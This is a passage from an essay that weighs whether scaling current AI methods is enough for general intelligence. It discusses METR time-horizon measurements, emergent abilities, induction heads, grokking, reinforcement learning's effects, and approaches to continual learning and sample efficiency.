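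Even below the ceiling, time-horizon estimates depend on method. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when it changed the task suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then reported a statistical mistake; correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart need not mean steady growth in ability.

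None of these errors is large enough to cancel a rise from minutes to hours. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also shows rapid progress. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. It estimated that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

We can learn little from these trends about the cause of progress. Suppose a task is a series of steps and a model has a small probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each. It will finish half of all tasks that are about 0.69/ε steps long, which is 69 steps if ε is 1 percent and 690 if ε is 0.1 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Either ordinary scaling or a new mechanism for noticing mistakes could halve the error rate repeatedly, and METR's chart would look the same in both cases.

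The companies' internal data is better evidence. METR examined Anthropic's between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

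Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check this. If METR is right, better methods are contributing a lot, and the rate of progress doesn't depend on compute growth alone. That fits poorly with the strong scaling hypothesis, but it isn't evidence for a single missing gear. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, which could just as easily mean many small improvements of the kind Hanson described.

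### Data, cost and reliability

The objection that follows most directly from the scaling law is that data is finite. If the training data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.142 however large the model gets. With the 2022 values, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.836, which is worse than the 1.806 expected from increasing both parameters and data tenfold. Patel's sceptic estimated in 2023 that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available.

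Developers can extend their training data by reusing text, adding images and video, or having models produce new material. Reinforcement learning produces new material because each scored attempt gives the model something new to learn from. This argument is convincing for programming and mathematics, where a model can generate problems and check answers almost without limit. It is weaker for managing a hospital, where a decision's results may take years to appear and no program can score them. A method that learned more from each example would also help, but it might count as a new component.

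Rising cost is a problem because each halving of the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times more compute. Patel's believer calculated that developers could scale GPT-4 up by a factor of 10,000 before the cost reached 1 percent of world output. By the formula, that increase would cut the avoidable loss to about a quarter. It would take between six and seven years if training compute grew fourfold every year.

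Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of scaling, and pretraining is no longer the only worthwhile way to spend money on improving models. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of any serious obstacle in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of these obstacles several times. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how low the loss must go to reach general intelligence. The claim that general intelligence is affordable therefore rests mostly on the abilities that models have gained so far.

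A sceptic can accept that models keep improving and still object that they are unreliable. A model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon, which few employers would accept. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks that had mixed results. The consistent failures could be a sign of a missing mechanism, or those tasks could just be harder. Since later models have longer horizons, scaling and better training have evidently overcome many such failures.

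METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's results suggest. He adds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but Naam is measuring performance in real research, which is much closer to what matters than METR's tasks are.

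METR has begun to test less tidy work itself. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities was still exponential. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

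We should expect this pattern if models improve mainly where software can grade their work. It is the best current evidence against the view that more of the same training is enough to produce general ability. Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that these are first measurements and that coding models also began with very low scores. But coding models had an automatic source of feedback as they improved, and nobody has an equally good one for judging whether an evaluation is useful.

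### What counts as scaling

If reasoning training and tools count as new components, scaling alone did not produce the recent gains. In that case, GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon without written reasoning better indicates what larger networks have achieved by themselves.

If they count as existing methods, scaling has an excellent record, but the hypothesis that scaling is enough becomes harder to refute. Almost any future method will build on an older one, so a supporter of scaling could call it an existing method as soon as it worked.

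Predictions that seem to support scaling are often compatible with a missing gear. Patel gave a 70 percent chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would lead to AGI by 2040. Finding a missing gear would count as algorithmic progress, so someone who believed in one could agree with him. Transformer quotes Hassabis as saying existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and that there is about an even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the first to bet on scaling, now says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

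To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would have to list the permitted methods in advance. A list for late 2026 might include a transformer whose weights stay fixed during use, pretraining on text and images, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, and a harness that saves notes. Developers could then scale any of these as far as they liked. If the first AGI needed weights that change while it works, the hypothesis would be false, even if adding that ability took only a few lines of code.

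## Abilities that appear during scaling

Scaling may itself produce a component that smaller models lack, because training can create components that nobody designed. A model's average loss falls smoothly with scale, but its scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. Such a jump might indicate that a new component has formed.

### Jumps in test scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could do almost no three-digit addition, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Wei and colleagues warned that better data might lower these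 thresholds, and models with one or two billion parameters can now do arithmetic and answer exam questions.

The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is close to a test of the missing-gear claim. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change. Scaling was therefore enough on this task, though a model that read in both directions might have succeeded with far less compute.

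Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
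|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As a model grows, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. This pattern assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not, but GPT-3's arithmetic scores roughly followed the pattern. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's improvement with size looked smooth. When they tested the smaller models on many more problems, even those did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

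This objection weakens the argument that a jump in scores is evidence of a new component, but the jump may still matter a great deal to users. Someone who needs a working program has little use for one that is 90 percent right. A model that goes from 1 percent to 82 percent of answers correct could become useful without any change in how it works.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam during training. Even when scored by the probability they gave to the correct option, the models began to improve only once their loss on text had fallen below a certain level. But later work on MMLU attributes much of the jump to models learning the multiple-choice format. Because a real jump can have such a minor cause, researchers have to look inside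 the network to find out whether a component has formed.

### Induction heads

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which calculates how much every token should draw on each earlier token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. One of their examples was the opening of a Harry Potter book, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the network predicts "Dursley" in two steps (the name is really several tokens, but this doesn't affect the principle):

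1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's internal record the identity of the token before it. The record for "Dursley" now includes the fact that it followed "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a record with "Mrs" as the preceding token. It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The head that does the second step is called the induction head. The procedure works even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is a general rule, not a memorized list of phrases. It also causes mistakes, as when the text first mentions "Mrs Potter". Models with induction heads predict "Potter" worse there than they did before the heads formed, because they predict "Dursley" instead.

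Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss fell unusually steeply, leaving a visible bump in its curve.

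Something else that formed at the same time might have caused the improvement, so the researchers also changed the models. One-layer transformers don't normally form induction heads, because the second step needs the output of the first. Heads search for tokens by their keys, so the researchers let each token's key include some of the previous token's key. One-layer models then learned from context too, and deeper models started doing so earlier. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

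They had no such removal tests for their largest models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) also cites work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning new tasks from examples to a different set of heads. Induction heads are therefore a proven mechanism for copying patterns, but they may not explain most of what large models can do with their context.

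### A circuit for addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a small transformer does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

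The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, so one value of k is not enough. The network adds the scores for five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 gets 1.4.

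Nanda and colleagues found this circuit because the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. They broke these patterns down into separate frequencies and found that only five were strong. Removing any one of the five from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved them. The circuit sends ten signals to the output, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Blocking all ten raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

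The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. Training penalized large weights, and the circuit needed smaller weights than memorizing did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never grokked.

A smooth process therefore produced a sudden change in the score, as in the 20-token example, but this time the network acquired a new mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different circuits for the same task.

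### Luck and prediction

Two training runs with the same design and data can end differently because their weights start from different random values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random starts. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size, as is usual, could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random starts. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule can't explain them.

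Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden jumps in ability in Pythia, a family of language models with many saved versions from each training run. They examined ten runs at each of five model sizes. Larger models were generally earlier to learn a task such as repeating a sequence, and more of them learned it at all. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version saved just after a jump into the version saved just before it. The earlier version could immediately do most of what the later one could. This is close to the most direct test for a missing gear, but the tasks were simple and the largest model tested had 410 million parameters.

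Researchers can now predict when some components will form. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens a model needs before induction heads appear is about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where C is the length of each training text in tokens and B is the number of texts the model sees before each update of its weights. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens if B is 16 and about 410 million if B is 512. Predictions and results had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, so more training produces induction heads, but a larger network doesn't produce them sooner.

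The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between such runs. In 30 small models, the time when the head for the first step formed predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly, typically 975 updates in advance. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, this sign also appeared in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. These results come from one author and small models, so they need independent confirmation. Neither method can predict a component nobody has identified, which is what a forecaster of AGI would most like to do.

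### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent, but with 64 attempts the base model would average 86 percent and the trained model only 50.

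In some experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve if given enough attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which base models overtook their trained versions once each had hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models solved almost nothing that the base models couldn't. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of a model with 14 billion parameters by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a smaller model got right only after training. The base model solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

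Part of the gain in such experiments comes from changes other than better reasoning. A model may learn to finish within its token limit or to put its answer in the required format. But in the school mathematics experiment, reasoning also improved modestly over another 2,000 training steps, with accuracy rising from 30 to 41 percent even when answers were scored regardless of format.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why results differ. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved even pass@128, but only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pretraining does cover familiar mathematics and programming tests heavily, so experiments on them may miss real gains. A 2026 conference paper listed in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K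 and Pass@1* (2026) supports another possibility, that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

Pass@k is also a weak test of whether an ability was already there. A language model gives some probability to every token, so with enough attempts it could produce any solution by chance. Getting a short numerical answer right once in 64 attempts may be partly luck. On a long task, a mistake at any step can ruin the result, so whether a model can do the task at all may depend on its reliability. By improving reliability, reinforcement learning can turn a model that fails at long projects into one that completes many of them, even if it creates no new mechanism.

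### When training doesn't supply the component

Induction heads and the addition circuit show that a distinct component with an abrupt effect can form during training without a new idea from researchers. So even if a small model lacks a component, researchers may not have to invent it. But induction heads and the addition circuit formed only under certain conditions.

Scaling can produce a component only if the network's design allows it. Aoyama and colleagues cite a result that a transformer with one attention layer can do the copying task only if its width grows exponentially. For someone who had only one-layer models, the ability to see which token came before another would have been a missing gear in the strict sense. Widening the network enough would have been impractical, but a small change to the keys was sufficient. Adding a second layer also worked, and most people would call that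 scaling.

The component also has to be useful for predicting the training data. Induction heads never formed when the training texts were 16 tokens long or shorter, probably because such short texts seldom repeat a pair of tokens. A much larger model trained on the same texts would have gained just as little from learning to copy.

Even when the design and the data are suitable, training may not produce the component in a reasonable time. Baherwani and colleagues trained models to predict how a row of coloured cells changes under a simple rule. The models learned this for short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps when the rows had 512 cells. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, models began to learn within about 100 steps.

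Reinforcement learning has a similar limit because it can reward only what a model sometimes does. If a model never completes a task, repeated attempts teach it nothing, so developers have to find easier tasks that lead up to that one or change the model's design.

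## Continual learning and learning from few examples

Continual learning is the component people most often say is missing from current AI. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training ends, so more training beforehand can't make it keep learning afterward. Continuing to train the model while it is in use could address this, but new training can destroy skills it learned earlier.

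### Why new training erases old skills

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by the other, then adds the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 1. In task B both inputs are 1, and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 0.

| Training | First weight | Second weight | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
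|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After learning A, the network answers B with 1, which is 2 too low. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1. The network now gets B right and A wrong. It could have solved both tasks with weights of 1 and 2, but nothing in the examples of B showed that the first weight was already correct.

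Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that it gets worse in larger language models. The brain seems to avoid it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, as in the last row of the table. They have to keep old data and pay to train on it again, though they don't have to repeat all of pretraining. This is practical for a company that updates one model every few months, but much less practical when thousands of copies each need to learn a different workplace.

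### Working from context and notes

A model with fixed weights can still use whatever is in its context. For each token in the context, a transformer stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, and uses them to process later tokens. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The cache takes 320 kilobytes per token, while the weights amount to 0.075 bits per token of training text. The model therefore stores about 35 million times as much for each token in its context as for each token it trained on.

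The detail stored in the cache helps a model learn quickly within a session, but it takes up a lot of memory. The weights of Llama 3 70B occupy 140 gigabytes, and its cache would be larger than that after about 430,000 tokens. Newer designs compress the cache, so this is not a fixed limit.

Patel mentions a common view that new employees need six months before they are worth their cost. If a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, as he estimates elsewhere, six months of full-time work comes to roughly 2 million words. The longest context windows hold nearly that much, at one or two million tokens. But an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so six months of watching a screen would take a billion. A context window could soon hold everything a new employee reads and hears at work, but not everything she sees.

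When the context fills up, the harness replaces it with a summary or fetches saved notes as needed. Anything not written down is lost. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill at all. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner play once and leave notes for the next.

### Three arguments for a new method

Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he asked why companies were training models separately to use a web browser or Excel if we would soon have a system that could learn such things the way a person does. He expected AGI within a decade or two.

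His 2026 essay is more hopeful about a solution, but he still thinks present training isn't enough. He argues that a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable for this training to work well. Models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an AI ordered the right item from a website. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding problem, but Amazon would block a thousand copies that practised on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but nobody can build a realistic imitation of an election campaign or a court case, so a model would have to learn these from a few real attempts.

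Patel suspects that models lack a training target, meaning a rule for what the weights should learn from a particular session. He no longer sees the network's architecture as the main obstacle. Such a rule would be a missing gear in the strict sense, since it would be a small addition to a system that already works. In his sketch of late 2027, models improve mainly through experience gained in use.

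Sutton wants a more thorough change. He and his former student Khurram Javed discuss their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any mind, so every mind relies on approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. They conclude that preparing a model in advance could never be enough, even with unlimited synthetic data. This is a good reason to expect that learning will always be useful, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights.

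Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure starts by giving each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. Suppose the first weight in the two-weight network has a step size one hundredth of the second's when training on B begins. The weights then end up at about 1.02 and 1.98, so the network gets B right and its answer to A is only 0.02 too high. It is hard to know which weights to protect. Javed says a network would have to learn this throughout its training, so developers would need to train a new model from scratch.

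The other part of the cure is meant to keep networks from gradually losing the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 experiment by Sutton's group, a network learned to tell apart one pair of image categories after another, and its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th. The group's algorithm, continual backprop, prevented this decline by regularly replacing little-used units with new random ones. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two parts over the next couple of years, so the full cure isn't yet available for large language models.

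Byrnes makes a narrower argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A person who studies a subject for months changes the connections in her brain many times. A model trained to imitate her has to reproduce the results of all those changes with fixed weights, which Byrnes thinks is impossible. He warns readers not to conclude from this that language models can't reach superintelligence.

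Byrnes proposes training a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Nobody has done this experiment, but he predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A transformer processes each token in a limited number of layers, and information can't go back from a later layer to an earlier one, so the model would have to work out the whole subject again for every token it wrote.

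A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied that written reasoning removes this limit, because the model can write down what it has worked out and feed that text back in through its first layers. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that these explanations are just more textbook material, which the model still has to understand from the beginning each time. The commenter also thought AI might automate AI research without having to learn anything as deep as linear algebra.

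Byrnes is right that the channel is narrow, since a token chosen from 128,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits. But a model can write thousands of tokens and keeps the cache for all of them. His argument gives a good reason to expect models to learn new and difficult concepts inefficiently from context, but it doesn't show that they can't learn them this way. Neither side knows how much of this learning most jobs require.

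### Why context and retraining might be enough

AI companies are betting that enough practice on varied tasks will teach models to pick up new skills within a session. If contexts also become long enough to hold months of work, models may not need to change their weights. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer also quotes researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei and Douglas have an obvious interest in this view, though they see research that outsiders don't.

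*When Memories Get Good* makes the more modest prediction that, if recent trends continue, notes and long contexts will provide a quite useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027. Earlier models tended to bring up saved notes where they were irrelevant, but newer ones use notes more sensibly and find details in long contexts more reliably. The prediction seems likely to hold, but such a memory could still fall well short of an experienced employee's.

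Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI would transform the world even if models never learned continually. He may be right, but that wouldn't settle whether general intelligence needs continual learning.

In 2025 a commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site told Patel that models usually failed for reasons other than their inability to learn on the job. They could not match what a programmer does in three hours, and learning on the job hardly matters over so short a period. The point was fair then, but models have since completed much longer tasks. If memory and the other abilities are complements, forgetting should now do more harm than it did in 2025, because models do more work that is worth remembering.

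Companies can also retrain a model frequently on records of its use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model receives more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on whether people accepted its suggestions. The method works because everyone is teaching the model the same thing. But a person who wants to teach a model something specific, Javed says, doesn't want to compete with 100,000 others. nathom makes a similar objection in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* to training a new model every month on successful coding sessions.

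A company could instead train its own copy of the model on its work. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten think the obstacle is cost rather than technology. When developers release a better model every few months, each company would have to repeat its training each time. A model that changes after release also raises a safety problem, because its developer's earlier tests may no longer apply.

### Methods that learn during use

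The safest way to change a model is to keep its weights fixed and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two narrow grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights, while a 4,096 by 8 grid and an 8 by 4,096 grid have 65,536 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. Removing the addition restores the original model, but an addition this small can't hold a large change in skills.

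SEAL, a method that researchers at MIT published in 2025, lets a model write its own training text. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and uses LoRA to train a small set of added weights on that text. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write text that leads to better answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained only on the passages. But as it learned several passages in a row, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

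Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is faster. A second network, trained beforehand, reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA addition for it, so the model needs no further training. A commenter cited it to Byrnes as evidence of rapid progress, and Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not what he meant by real continual learning.

Patel's preferred candidate for the missing training target is on-policy self-distillation, which uses two versions of the same model. The teacher has all of a long session in its context, and the student does not. The student attempts a task, and for each token it writes, training compares the probabilities that the two versions assign. If, after Monday's session, the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to checking the log files first and the student gives 0.1, training moves the student towards 0.9. Where the two agree, the weights hardly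 change, which should limit how much the student forgets.

This method needs no outside score, so it could work for tasks that software can't grade. However, the student can learn only what the teacher learned in context. If Byrnes is right about difficult new concepts, the teacher wouldn't understand them, so the student couldn't learn them from it.

Other researchers train the model on its context as it reads. In a 2025 method called end-to-end test-time training, the model can look back only over recent text, and it stores the rest by adjusting some of its weights to predict the text better. The starting weights are trained to work well after these adjustments. With 128,000 tokens of context, a model with 3 billion parameters ran 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary transformer and predicted text about equally well. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, so the method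 is reasonable for general understanding but poorly suited to remembering details such as which module failed.

Google's Titans design adds a small memory network to a larger model that stays fixed. The memory network updates its own weights while the system is in use, mostly when something surprises it. In simplified form, the update is

M_new = (1 − a)M_old − b·g,

where M stands for the memory's weights, g is the gradient of its prediction error on the new text, a sets how fast old contents fade, and b sets how strongly it reacts to errors. If the memory predicted the text correctly, g is close to zero and the system stores almost nothing.

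Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to several speeds. Fast layers change immediately in response to new information, while slow layers stay stable to preserve what the system already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests measured how well it kept memories, not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, said he doubted that his work was enough.

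These methods show that a model can store new information in its weights during use, but none of the experiments comes close to showing a model that improves at a job over months.

### Learning from few examples

Continual learning differs from sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example. A system could keep everything it learned and still learn very slowly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagines an assistant that learns continually but needs 100 times as many examples as a person. Nobody would want it, because someone would have to show it each task 500 to 1,000 times.

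Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is correct for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

One objection is that evolution had already done much of a child's learning. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain it. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but it has 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have given us anything like a pretrained network, but it could have given us a better way of learning, which would have to be compact enough to fit in the genome along with the instructions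 for the rest of the body. This fits the idea of a missing gear, though a compact method may still be hard to find.

Children also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that, counting all of this, they take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have about 1,000 times as much data as a child who takes in 100 billion. He doubts that sensory data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else. But a blind child still hears and touches things, so the senses together could still teach us a lot even if no single one is essential.

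Larger models learn more from each token, but the scaling law suggests that this saves far too little data to close a 1,000-fold gap, let alone a million-fold one. With the law's 2022 values, even an infinitely large model would need about a fifth of Chinchilla's training data to reach the same loss, or about a seventh with the corrected values. Patel's own calculation gives a tenth. The law applies only to one method of training, so a better method might save much more.

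Some of the gap exists because developers had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it. In the BabyLM challenge, research groups have trained small models on at most 100 million words and roughly matched GPT-2's command of language. But these models fall far short of an adult in knowledge and reasoning.

A learner can also make up for scarce experience by practising in simulation. EfficientZero, a game-playing system from 2021, could beat a novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it simulated dozens of games for each step it took in the real one. Patel suggests that future models might write simulations of their own work and train on them overnight. He calls this speculative, since a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

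Ilya Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is poor generalization. In the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who masters every technique of competitive programming over 10,000 hours of practice, but has a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He also suggests that models do better on tests than in real work because researchers take ideas for training tasks from the tests, and what the models learn doesn't carry over well.

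Sutskever also answered the objection from evolution. Evolution may have prepared us to see and walk, but it had no time to prepare us for mathematics or programming, and people still learn these quickly and reliably. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning than models do. This is the best argument that something is missing, because it doesn't depend on counting tokens. It describes current models less well, because they have become much better at long tasks since he made it.

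Slow learning may matter less than one would expect from the ratios. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. O'Neill, a researcher at the AI company Baseten, accepts the million-fold gap but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". A trained model can often learn a new format or rule from a few examples in its context. Slow training is therefore a serious obstacle only for skills that a model can't learn in context and developers can't train in advance.

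### Which results would decide it

*A Definition of AGI* tests long-term memory by having a model recall stories, sequences and events after a delay, and keep following a user's preferences without reminders. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10. As of August 2026, the project's page gave no scores for later models. The tests measure only the model's own memory, so a score of zero doesn't show how far good notes could replace it.

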